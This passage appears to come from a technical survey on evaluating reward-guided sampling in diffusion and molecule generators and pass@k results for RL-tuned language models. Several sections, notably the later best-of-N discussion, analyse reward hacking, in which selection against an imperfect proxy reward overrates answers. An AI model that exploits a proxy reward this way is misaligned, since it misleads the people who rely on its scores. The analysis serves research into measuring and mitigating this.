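These estimates are too low if each further doubling of N adds less than the last, as it does for a bell curve. For the aesthetic score, the table implies an N of about 50, while extrapolating from a bell curve gives about 75. Either way, best-of-N could match SVDD-PM's top-10 quantile with a few times more computation. For drug-likeness, an N of about 25 instead of 10 might be enough.

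On enhancers and ribosomal load, best-of-N would need at least about a hundred times more computation to match SVDD-PM. This could mean that high-scoring sequences are very rare under the base model and that looking ahead is the only practical way to find them. It could also mean that SVDD-PM has found sequences that the reward network scores too highly. The quantiles can't distinguish these explanations because the same network guided the search and scored the results. Re-scoring the best tenth with a held-out predictor would help to tell them apart.

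### A higher median with a lower top-10 quantile

The October preprint shows a different pattern for SMC on two of the molecular rewards:

| Reward | Base median | SMC median | Base top-10 | SMC top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesisability | 0.652 | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.812 | 0.722 |

SMC improved median synthesisability a lot and median drug-likeness slightly, but its top-10 quantile was worse than with no steering on both measures.

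The gap between the two quantiles also shows how tightly the upper scores cluster. In the SMC batch, 40% of the molecules have a synthesisability between 0.786 and 0.796. The same share of base-model molecules spans 0.652 to 0.803, a range about 15 times as wide.

One in ten SMC molecules scores at least 0.722 on drug-likeness. For the base model, this score lies between the median and the top-20% quantile of 0.771, so roughly 30% of its molecules reach it. Ten independent draws from the base model have about a 97% chance of including at least one molecule that reaches 0.722, compared with 65% for ten independent draws from the SMC results. Ten molecules from the same SMC batch could do worse because they may all be similar.

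The tilted distribution that SMC targets can't explain the fall in the top-10 quantile. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so the share of outputs above any cut-off can't fall. Every quantile of the exact tilted distribution is therefore at least as high as the base model's, for any α. If the rewards are normally distributed, tilting raises every quantile by the same amount, so a tilt that raised the median synthesisability by 0.134 would also have raised the top-10 quantile to about 0.94.

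The fall must come from the sampler or from chance. One likely cause is that resampling eliminates lineages. As Li and colleagues describe it, SMC resamples after every denoising step, and the molecule model takes 1,000 steps. In a batch of 60, the size they used for their SMC images of a cat, all the final samples would on average share an ancestor only about 120 steps before the end, even with equal weights. The batch would then contain variations on one molecule, with similar scores. A larger batch would keep separate lineages for longer.

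Errors in the look-ahead value, which are largest early in sampling, could make this worse. When SMC drops a sample because of a bad estimate, the batch loses everything that could have developed from that sample, whereas in SVDD the same error affects only the choice between candidates for one sample.

The shared ancestry also makes the SMC quantiles less certain than they would be with the same number of independent molecules. The drop of 0.007 in synthesisability could easily be chance. The drop of 0.09 in drug-likeness is less likely to be chance, but it could still come from a few unlucky batches.

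SVDD's scores did not fall this way on either reward. Its top-10 quantile for drug-likeness was above 0.92 in both forms, and at least a fifth of its molecules reached the maximum synthesisability score. Both forms raised the upper scores that SMC had lowered.

DPS gives another example of why one quantile isn't enough. On enhancers, its top-20 quantile is 2.68, below best-of-N's 3.00, but its top-10 quantile is 3.85, above best-of-N's 3.52. DPS produced fewer good sequences than best-of-N but more very good ones. A laboratory that can test only the highest-scoring sequences would prefer DPS, if the predicted scores are right.

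### Problems in the October table

In nearly every row of the October table, the interval for the top-10 quantile is about 0.6 times as wide as the interval for the median. This is surprisingly regular. In the large-sample formula, the standard error is the uncertainty in rank divided by the density of scores, and the uncertainties in rank alone have a ratio of

√(0.1 · 0.9) / √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

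The full standard errors have this ratio only if the scores are equally dense at both quantiles. For a bell curve, which thins out towards the top, the ratio is about 1.4. The base model's synthesisability scores also thin out towards the top, from about 31% of molecules per 0.1 of reward between the median and the top-20 quantile to 19% between the top-20 and top-10 quantiles.

Li and colleagues most likely left out the density or used one value for both quantiles. This is an inference, because they don't explain in the October text how they computed the intervals. If the median's interval is correct and the scores follow a bell curve, the top-10 interval should be about 2.3 times as wide as the one in the table. If the median's interval has the same problem, both need to be recomputed from the raw scores.

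The text also doesn't give the number of samples behind the quantiles, so readers can't recompute the intervals. This matters most where SVDD's lead is small. With the base model's spread of aesthetic scores, 500 independent images would give a 95% interval of about ±0.04 for the top-10 quantile, and SVDD-PM's lead of 0.13 over best-of-N would be convincing. With 60 images, the interval would be about ±0.12, and the lead could be noise. Both intervals would be wider if some images shared a prompt.

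Both forms of SVDD have a top-10 quantile of 1.000 for synthesisability, the highest possible score, so this quantile can't show which form is better or whether a further change to the method helps. The median or the share of molecules at the maximum would be more informative. Reporting the quantile as 1.000 plus or minus a margin would also include scores above 1.000, which no molecule can have.

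For DPS on compressibility, the October table gives a median of −60.1 and a top-10 quantile of −61.2, which is impossible because the best 10% of samples can't have a lower cut-off than the best 50%. The early preprint gives the same top-10 quantile and a top-20 quantile of −67.1, which is consistent. The median is therefore probably the wrong entry, and it should be no higher than −67.1 if the samples are the same.

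This error can change the ranking of the methods. Best-of-N has a top-20 quantile of −63.2 in the early preprint, so its median can't be higher. A DPS median of −60.1 would put DPS ahead for a typical image, although best-of-N beats it at both the top-20 and top-10 quantiles.

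## What reward quantiles miss, and what to report beside them

Even a correctly computed quantile depends only on the proxy rewards. It doesn't show whether samples with similar rewards also look alike, or whether a sample with a high reward is as good as that reward suggests. If researchers copied every sample in a large batch ten times, its quantiles would hardly change.

### Similar images with different scores

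In an appendix to their comparison of SVDD and SMC, Li and colleagues describe steering Stable Diffusion towards a high aesthetic score for the prompt "cat", using SMC with a batch of 60 and SVDD with 20 candidates per step. Most of the SMC images looked alike, while the SVDD images were much more varied. The SMC rewards were still spread out, so the quantiles did not reveal the repetition.

Similar images can get different scores because the aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes an image's CLIP vector as input, and lighting or fur texture can change that vector. Images with a recent common ancestor differ in these details. Even small differences can matter, because only 0.36 points separate the base model's median from its top-10 quantile.

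The effective sample size doesn't detect the repetition either, even before resampling resets it, and it can be higher for a less varied batch. Sixty near-copies tend to have similar look-ahead values, so unless α is very small, their weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size is close to 60. Sixty very different cats would probably have more varied values and so a lower effective sample size.

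The "cat" comparison covers one prompt, and Li and colleagues judged the variety by eye. The result is consistent with the expectation that repeated resampling should reduce variety in a small batch, but it doesn't show how much variety is lost on other prompts.

### A check on 512 molecules

Li and colleagues also compared 512 molecules from the base model with 512 that SVDD had steered towards easy synthesis. The test set in the table is a collection of real molecules. A scaffold is a molecule's rings and the links between them.

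| Measure | Base model | SVDD | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Molecules absent from the training set | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Unique molecules | 100% | 93.75% | Base model |
| Fréchet ChemNet Distance to the test set | 22.28 | 21.57 | SVDD |
| Similarity to the nearest test molecule | 0.299 | 0.344 | SVDD |
| Scaffold similarity to the test set | 0.003 | 0.084 | SVDD |
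| Fragment similarity to the test set | 0.827 | 0.780 | Base model |
| Difference in graph structure from the test set | 0.026 | 0.077 | Base model |
| Stable molecules | 29.03% | 47.83% | SVDD |
| Atoms with correct valence | 92.56% | 90.95% | Base model |

Li and colleagues conclude that SVDD can generate a diverse set of plausible molecules. The evidence that the molecules are plausible is mixed, and there is little evidence of diversity because uniqueness is the only measure here that compares the generated molecules with each other. The other measures check each molecule separately or compare the batch with real molecules.

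The Fréchet ChemNet Distance compares the distributions of two sets of molecules, so it can respond to a loss of variety but also to other changes. *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018) tested the measure on deliberately biased sets of real molecules, and the measure clearly detected sets with low drug-likeness and sets of molecules that dissolve unusually well in fat. A steered model could therefore lose variety and still improve its distance by becoming more realistic in other ways.

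A uniqueness of 93.75% means that 480 of the 512 molecules were distinct and 32 were repeats. If SVDD drew evenly from a fixed pool of molecules, a pool of about 4,000 would produce that many repeats. The base model produced no repeats, which would have a 5% chance of happening with a pool of about 44,000 and a lower chance with a smaller pool. On this assumption, the fall of six percentage points in uniqueness corresponds to at least a tenfold fall in the size of the effective pool.

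The assumption may be wrong. SVDD would have the same uniqueness if it had produced one molecule 33 times and otherwise been as varied as the base model. Uniqueness also depends on the number of samples, so the percentage means little without it. Drawing 10,000 molecules from the pool of 4,000 would give a uniqueness of about 37%.

### Measures of diversity

The most common measure for images is the mean pairwise distance. For n samples it is

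D = (sum of d(x_i, x_j) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where d is the distance between two samples. LPIPS computes d by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to the two images at several layers. DreamSim uses networks tuned on people's judgements of which images look more alike, and it responds more to layout and content. For molecules, d is usually one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in either.

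The Vendi score estimates how many different samples a batch effectively contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs, in which each sample has similarity 1 with itself. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues λ_i gives numbers that add up to one, and the score is

V = exp(−Σ λ_i · log λ_i).

Suppose a batch of four contains two copies of image A and two copies of image B, and A and B have nothing in common. Two of the six pairs have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean distance is 0.67. With similarity defined as one minus distance, the table divided by four has the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2, the number of different images. Other batches of four give these results:

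| Batch | Unique samples | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four samples with nothing in common | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | 50% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four samples, every pair 0.67 apart | 100% | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Four near-copies, every pair 0.02 apart | 100% | 0.02 | 1.10 |

The mean pairwise distance can be the same for two pairs of duplicates as for four moderately different samples, though the second batch gives a user more choice. The Vendi score distinguishes them, but it can't exceed the number of samples, so researchers should compare methods at equal batch sizes. Both measures also have the faults of the distance they use. If the distance mostly reflects colour, a hundred cats in the same pose against differently coloured backgrounds will count as varied.

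The share of unique molecules has the opposite fault, since any change makes a molecule count as different. Adding one carbon atom at different positions on the same molecule can produce a long list of unique molecules. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar weakness in novelty, the share of molecules absent from the training set. It uses a deliberately useless generator, AddCarbon, which copies a random training molecule and inserts one carbon atom. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, lists AddCarbon's uniqueness as 99.9% and its novelty as 100%. AddCarbon's molecules do differ from each other, because it copies many different ones, but they aren't new in any useful sense.

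Counting distinct scaffolds avoids some of this, because adding a carbon to a side chain leaves the scaffold unchanged. But replacing one ring atom creates a new scaffold even if the molecule hardly changes, and molecules with the same scaffold can have very different side chains. Molecules without rings have no scaffold, so the count needs a rule for them. Like uniqueness, the share of distinct scaffolds usually falls as the number of samples grows.

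None of these measures accounts for quality. Images of random noise could score well on diversity, so a high value is desirable only if the samples are also good. For text-to-image models, researchers should compute diversity separately for each prompt and then average it, because a model that always draws the same picture for a given prompt still looks varied when images from many prompts are pooled.

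### When the best scores are overestimates

Quantiles of the proxy reward also don't show how many high scores are wrong. Suppose the proxy and true rewards of a batch are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top 10% of samples by proxy reward then average 1.76 on the proxy and 1.23 (0.7 × 1.76) on the true reward. Only about 47% of them are also in the top 10% by true reward.

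The correlation can be lower among steered samples for two reasons. First, selection narrows the range of proxy rewards but leaves the errors as large as before. Within the best 10% above, the correlation is only about 0.37, so the proxy is much worse at ranking samples that have already been selected. Second, steering can move the model towards outputs with larger errors. In the earlier four-output example, this lowered the true reward of the best 10% to zero.

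Li and colleagues ran SVDD-PM without protection against over-optimisation, so its top-10 quantiles for learned rewards may include overestimates of this kind.

### Control models for molecules

Renz and colleagues looked for such overestimates by scoring molecules with separately trained models. For each of three proteins, JAK2, EGFR and DRD2, they split a set of molecules with known activity in half and trained three random forests, which are classifiers made up of many decision trees. A molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it to be active.

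- The **optimisation model** learned from the first half, and its score served as the proxy reward.
- The **model control** learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The **data control** learned from the second half.

Three search methods each ran ten times per protein: a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm, and a language model for molecules written as strings. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores in every case, and that the data control score sometimes stagnated or fell. The data control score also lagged further behind the optimisation score than the model control score did. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model and of its training data. They recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

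Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that the classifiers gave different scores to the same molecules before any search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and compared their optimisation and data control scores. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would show a gap between the two scores without exploiting anything new.

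Langevin and colleagues tested whether this disagreement could explain the whole gap by calculating the control scores expected at each stage of a search, given its optimisation scores. The observed control scores didn't fall below the expected 95% range. The test is lenient because the range covers individual scores, while the observed curves are averages, which vary much less.

Langevin and colleagues then ran the same search methods on two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand. For a fourth protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one molecule from each pair in each half. For JAK2, they used larger forests with less finely divided trees. The gap largely disappeared in both tasks. But they had also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside, instead of a random sample from a large database. The retests don't separate the effect of more consistent classifiers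 from the effect of starting closer to the classifiers' training data.

The reply makes a good case that the classifiers caused much of the original gap, since the data sets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules and as few as 40 active ones. For someone reading a top-10 quantile, though, it matters little whether the search or the classifier caused the gap, because the samples that a single imperfect model scores highest are on average worse than their scores suggest, even if they were picked only by sorting a list.

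In the retests, the language model still produced molecules that a chemist would reject, with repeated tetrazole rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control models didn't flag them. All the forests represented each molecule as a list of its substructures and learned from similar data, so they could easily miss the same flaws.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps address both gaps. Researchers should apply them to the base model and every steered model, with the same number of samples from each.

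1. Report the median and the top-10 quantile of the proxy reward.
2. Score the same samples with a held-out reward. Report its median for all samples and for the 10% with the highest proxy rewards.
3. Remove near-duplicates, then repeat steps 1 and 2 and report how many samples remain.
4. Report a diversity measure for the original batch and for its best 10% by proxy.
5. Give an interval for every number.

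The samples that the proxy would choose are the ones a user would get, so in step 2 their held-out reward is more informative than the top-10 quantile of each reward computed separately. The quantiles alone aren't enough, since in the correlation example both are 1.28 although the two rewards share fewer than half of their best samples.

Step 3 can be done by going through the samples from highest to lowest proxy reward and keeping each one only if it differs enough from all those already kept. The threshold for this difference should be fixed in advance. Suppose a batch of 1,000 molecules has 200 copies of one that scores 9, and 800 distinct others with scores spread evenly from 0 to 8. The top-10 quantile is 9 before removing the extra copies and about 7.2 afterwards. Removing low-scoring duplicates would raise the quantile instead, which is why the number of remaining samples matters.

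The ordinary bootstrap gives misleading intervals for steps 3 and 4. Drawing samples with replacement creates duplicates, so a batch of all-different molecules would appear only about 63% unique. Researchers can avoid this by removing duplicates and measuring diversity within each prompt, then resampling whole prompts and averaging. With a single prompt, or none, they can generate several independent batches and treat each as one unit.

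Calculating the held-out reward takes most of the compute. If it is a slow simulation, scoring the best 100 of 1,000 samples and a random 100 from the whole batch gives most of the information with a fifth of the simulations. Comparing all pairs among 1,000 samples takes 499,500 comparisons, which is quick for molecules but slower for images compared using a neural network. With ten images for each of 100 prompts, comparing only images from the same prompt takes 4,500 comparisons.

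Using a held-out reward can also reduce the data available for training. Langevin and colleagues object that setting data aside for a control model may be impossible with small datasets and would weaken the model that guides the search. Splitting 40 active molecules in half, for example, leaves only 20 in each half. The objection is weaker for the enhancers in Li and colleagues' comparison, because that dataset has about 700,000 sequences. Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more data, which also suggests that halving a large dataset does little harm.

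### When the held-out reward shares the errors

A held-out reward gives the right average for the selected samples, however noisy it is, if its errors are unbiased and independent of the proxy's. Shared errors make that average too high. In the correlation example, suppose both scorers equal the true reward plus an error of the same size. The best 10% of samples by proxy then have an average true reward of 1.23. Their held-out average is 1.87 if the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.51, the same as the proxy average, if the errors are identical.

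One common cause is shared training data. In *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023), the generator and the property predictor learned from the same set of patents. The paper distinguishes "reusing bias", which comes from training and evaluating with the same data, from "misspecification bias", which arises when a predictor scores molecules far from its training data. A second predictor trained on separate data reduces reusing bias, but it may be just as unreliable on molecules unlike those it was trained on.

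Scorers can also share assumptions. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 perspective on drug design, describes generators that attach long, flexible chains to a molecule. The chains raise the docking score by touching more of the protein, but they make the molecule harder to synthesise and less able to cross cell membranes. A second docking program that also rewards contact may overrate the same molecules. The perspective recommends checking with a different kind of method, such as a simulation of how the molecules move. For images, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor both build on CLIP, so they may miss the same defects.

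Researchers can estimate how much two scorers' errors overlap by using outputs that have known true rewards and that neither scorer saw in training. They subtract the true reward from each scorer's prediction and correlate the two sets of errors. High-scoring outputs matter most for this test, and steered outputs are better than ordinary ones, because errors that are independent on familiar molecules may be correlated on unfamiliar ones.

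Measuring the true reward of a steered molecule usually requires a laboratory. *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (Gendreau, Turk and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated assays instead, which give the true value for any molecule. For a real protein, a chemist who can test 20 molecules could choose ten from the top of the proxy ranking and ten at random from the rest. If the first ten bind no better than the others, the chemist has little reason to trust the top-10 quantile.

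## Language models: one answer against the best of many

A computer can check a language model's answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and to programming tasks with tests, which makes the best of many samples easy to measure. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers have compared pass@1 with pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve while narrowing the range of answers it tries.

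### Estimating the best of k

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers generate n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The estimate is unbiased because each group is itself a set of k independent answers. With one correct answer out of ten, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimated pass@5 is 0.5. Putting c/n = 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41, and this shortcut is too low on average.

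Pass@k and top quantiles both describe the best of many samples, but pass@k applies only to answers that are either right or wrong, and researchers compute it for each problem before averaging. A top-10% quantile would be useless for such answers. Pooled over all problems, it would be 1 if more than a tenth of the answers were correct and 0 if fewer were, and a few easy problems could provide enough correct answers to make it 1.

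For a graded reward, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected maximum of k samples. If r_(i) is the i-th smallest of n rewards, it is the best reward in C(i−1, k−1) of the possible groups, so the estimate is

the sum, for i from k to n, of r_(i) · C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k).

The median of the best of 10 samples is at the 93rd percentile of single samples, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. The top-10 quantile is roughly the median of the best of six or seven samples.

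The ranking of two methods can depend on k, the number of draws. In the earlier example of two methods that generate ten molecules each, method B has the higher mean, but the expected maximum of two draws is about 6.6 for both. With three draws, the expected maximum is 7.5 for A and 6.8 for B, and with five it is 8.7 for A and 7.0 for B.

### A worked crossover

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.1. After tuning, the model solves 40 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 60.

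| k | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 40% |

The tuned model is much better for someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can generate five or more answers and recognise a correct one.

The curves would look almost the same if the tuned model solved each of the other 60 problems once in a thousand attempts. Its pass@50 would be 43%, but its pass@5,000 would exceed 99%. Failure at any finite k therefore doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. But a very large k gives almost full credit for problems the model rarely solves. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k then approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

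### The crossovers of 2025

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossovers of this kind in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, they compared tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to competition questions, with k up to 128 or 1,024. They also tested models for programming and for problems with images.

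The tuned models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The tuned model solved 19 of those and no others. In a range of programming problems, the tuned model failed to solve four that the starting model could solve, and solved one that the starting model could not.

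Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently, but only solutions the base model could already produce. They supported this by showing that the base model assigns high probability to the tuned model's answers, though they checked only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

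They also ran six training algorithms themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The results for GRPO, one of the six, at three stages of training were:

| Model | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
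| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These numbers are more favourable to RLVR than the conclusion is. At the first stage, three of the six algorithms had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500. The clear loss came later, when GRPO was gaining little on new problems. At 128 problems per step, the model saw each training problem about 29 times in 450 steps, so repetition may explain some of the loss.

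In a separate test, Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot. Raising the tuned model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more random, improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap.

### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for five of six, and the tuned model for four of six. The crossovers also appeared on programming problems, where guesswork is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

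Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model tuned with the DAPO method scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

They used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. But such a judge is a proxy reward, and at k = 1,024 a single wrongly accepted solution makes a problem count as solved. Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by checking solutions by hand, but they covered few problems. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it can't explain the results in programming.

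Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof applies to problems where the sampled answers include both successes and failures. If every sampled answer fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, argues that it can, provided the training is long and covers varied subjects. The table above suggests that long training on a small set of problems does not have this effect.

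*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reconciles some of this evidence. It followed individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some problems that the base model could not, but lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has made real gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

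It is less clear how often tuning produces such gains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before tuning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Sustained training modestly improved the model's reasoning, but the model gained much more from learning to format its answers. These problems are easy by current standards, so new abilities may be more likely to show up on harder ones.

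### Token limits and chance

Some published crossovers may be measurement artefacts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that the estimates for every k come from the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang computed an interval for the whole difference curve and accepted a crossover only if the tuned model was clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one.

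Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, including the four mathematics models from one training project that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of all four crossed at values of k between 25 and 74, but only one met the criterion, and narrowly. After a correction for testing many models, none of the nine met it. These results don't refute Yue and colleagues' finding, because Yang used different problems and his tests had little power to detect small losses. He found that adding problems improves detection far more than adding answers per problem. For one model, 4,000 problems with 128 answers each gave an 88% chance of detecting the loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 answers each.

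The token limit matters because an answer that hits the limit before finishing counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the base version of a model called DeepScaleR hit the limit in 31% of its answers and the tuned version in 12%. The curves didn't cross at that limit. At 16,000 tokens they crossed without meeting the criterion, and at 32,000 they met it.

Yang then tested four tuned models on 1,060 competition problems with 32,000 tokens and 128 answers per problem. The table shows each tuned model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

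| Tuned model | Parameters | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Established crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Long training thus didn't protect ProRL from a crossover. The losses are also much smaller than the 9 points on Minerva.

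### Why a model loses problems it could solve

At k = 128, the lead in Yang's experiment is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of lost ones, divided by 1,060. DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 problems, about 3%, which implies that they gained 11 or 12. Without the lost problems, neither model would have a crossover.

Most hard problems that the tuned models could still solve became easier. On the problems they could no longer solve, a single wrong answer made up more than half of their attempts, and in about half of these cases it was also the base model's most common mistake. Tuning had opposite effects on two AIME problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, 105 attempts succeeded on one problem and none on the other.

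In a controlled test, Yang trained five copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, four with different versions of GRPO and one on written solutions. The base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, compared with about four after GRPO and nine after training on written solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base near k = 200, though only one of these crossovers met Yang's criterion. At k = 4,096, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base, and the model trained on written solutions solved 24 more.

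In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) offers a theory of such losses that treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, and training as an exponential tilt towards the strategies that succeed most often. Suppose that, of 100 problems, strategy A solves 60 and strategy B the other 40, and the base model uses each strategy half the time. If training makes the model use A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 58%, but pass@5 falls from 97% to 76%.

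Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. A crossover must follow if the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without making any problem harder. The theory fixes the list of strategies and how well each one works, so it assumes that training can't create a strategy or improve one. That is much of what the debate is about, although Liu presents his result as settling it.

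### Tasks with many steps

The results look different when a model acts as an agent, using tools and responding to what happens. Zhai and Shao (2026) report in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the tuned agent's lead over its base model grew with k. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found tuned agents ahead as k increased, on four benchmarks that included programming and database queries.

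Small differences in accuracy at each step compound over a long task. Over 20 steps, an agent that chooses correctly 50% of the time at each step completes the task about once in a million runs, while one that chooses correctly 90% of the time completes it in 12% of runs. The first agent could in principle catch up with more attempts per task, but the number needed, k, would be impractically large.

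Zhu and colleagues found that tuning didn't improve every step. In identical situations, the tuned model chose the better action in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in a grid game. After an inserted mistake, these shares rose to 67% and 66%. The tuned agents were mainly better at recovering from mistakes, which takes extra turns. When turns were tightly limited, their lead shrank, and the base model overtook them on some tasks.

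### Where the question stands

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. RLVR on single-answer mathematics can make a model fail on some problems that its base could solve, and in two small models these losses outweigh the gains at large k. This doesn't happen in every model. A crossover also doesn't show that the tuned model has learned nothing, since the same training can make a model able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. For agents with enough turns, the tuned models do better at large k in both comparisons.

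Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about much larger models and training runs. It is also unclear which problems a model will stop being able to solve, since two problems with the same initial success rate can end up with success rates at opposite extremes.

### Choosing an answer without a perfect checker

A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct answer. In the worked crossover example, suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes a random accepted answer from 50 attempts. With the base model, that answer is correct 69% of the time, although pass@50 is 99.5%. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, the base model's figure falls to 36%, below the tuned model's 39%.

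Best-of-N replaces the checker with a learned reward, and increasing N can then do harm, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a worst-case result. If ε is the reward model's typical error (the root mean square over the base model's answers), best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result by at least about

0.17 · ε · √N.

The square root comes from rare answers. An answer with probability 3/N can be overrated by ε · √(N/3) without raising the typical error above ε, and N draws include it at least 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the possible overestimate is about 0.6 at N = 100 and 5.8 at N = 10,000. A reward with a limited range caps this growth, and a real reward model may not make its worst errors on such answers. Still, when N is large, a small typical error does not guarantee that the selected answer is scored accurately.

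*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward too strongly must eventually lower the true reward. It proposes HedgeTune, a method that searches for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks. In the earlier four-output example, where a large N lowered the true reward, HedgeTune should choose a small N. The paper reports that this kind of hedging clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-N with little extra overhead. Finding the peak requires some information about the true reward, and a setting tuned on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

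The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. If that number is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, an answer that beats a share u of the base model's answers becomes

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u))

times as likely. This is close to the exponential factor in the tilted distribution, and when rewards are evenly spread, the paper proves that the difference in KL divergence is negligible. The method is therefore a cheap way to approximate the tilt. It doesn't correct the reward, so it still needs a sensible μ.

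### Training for the best of k

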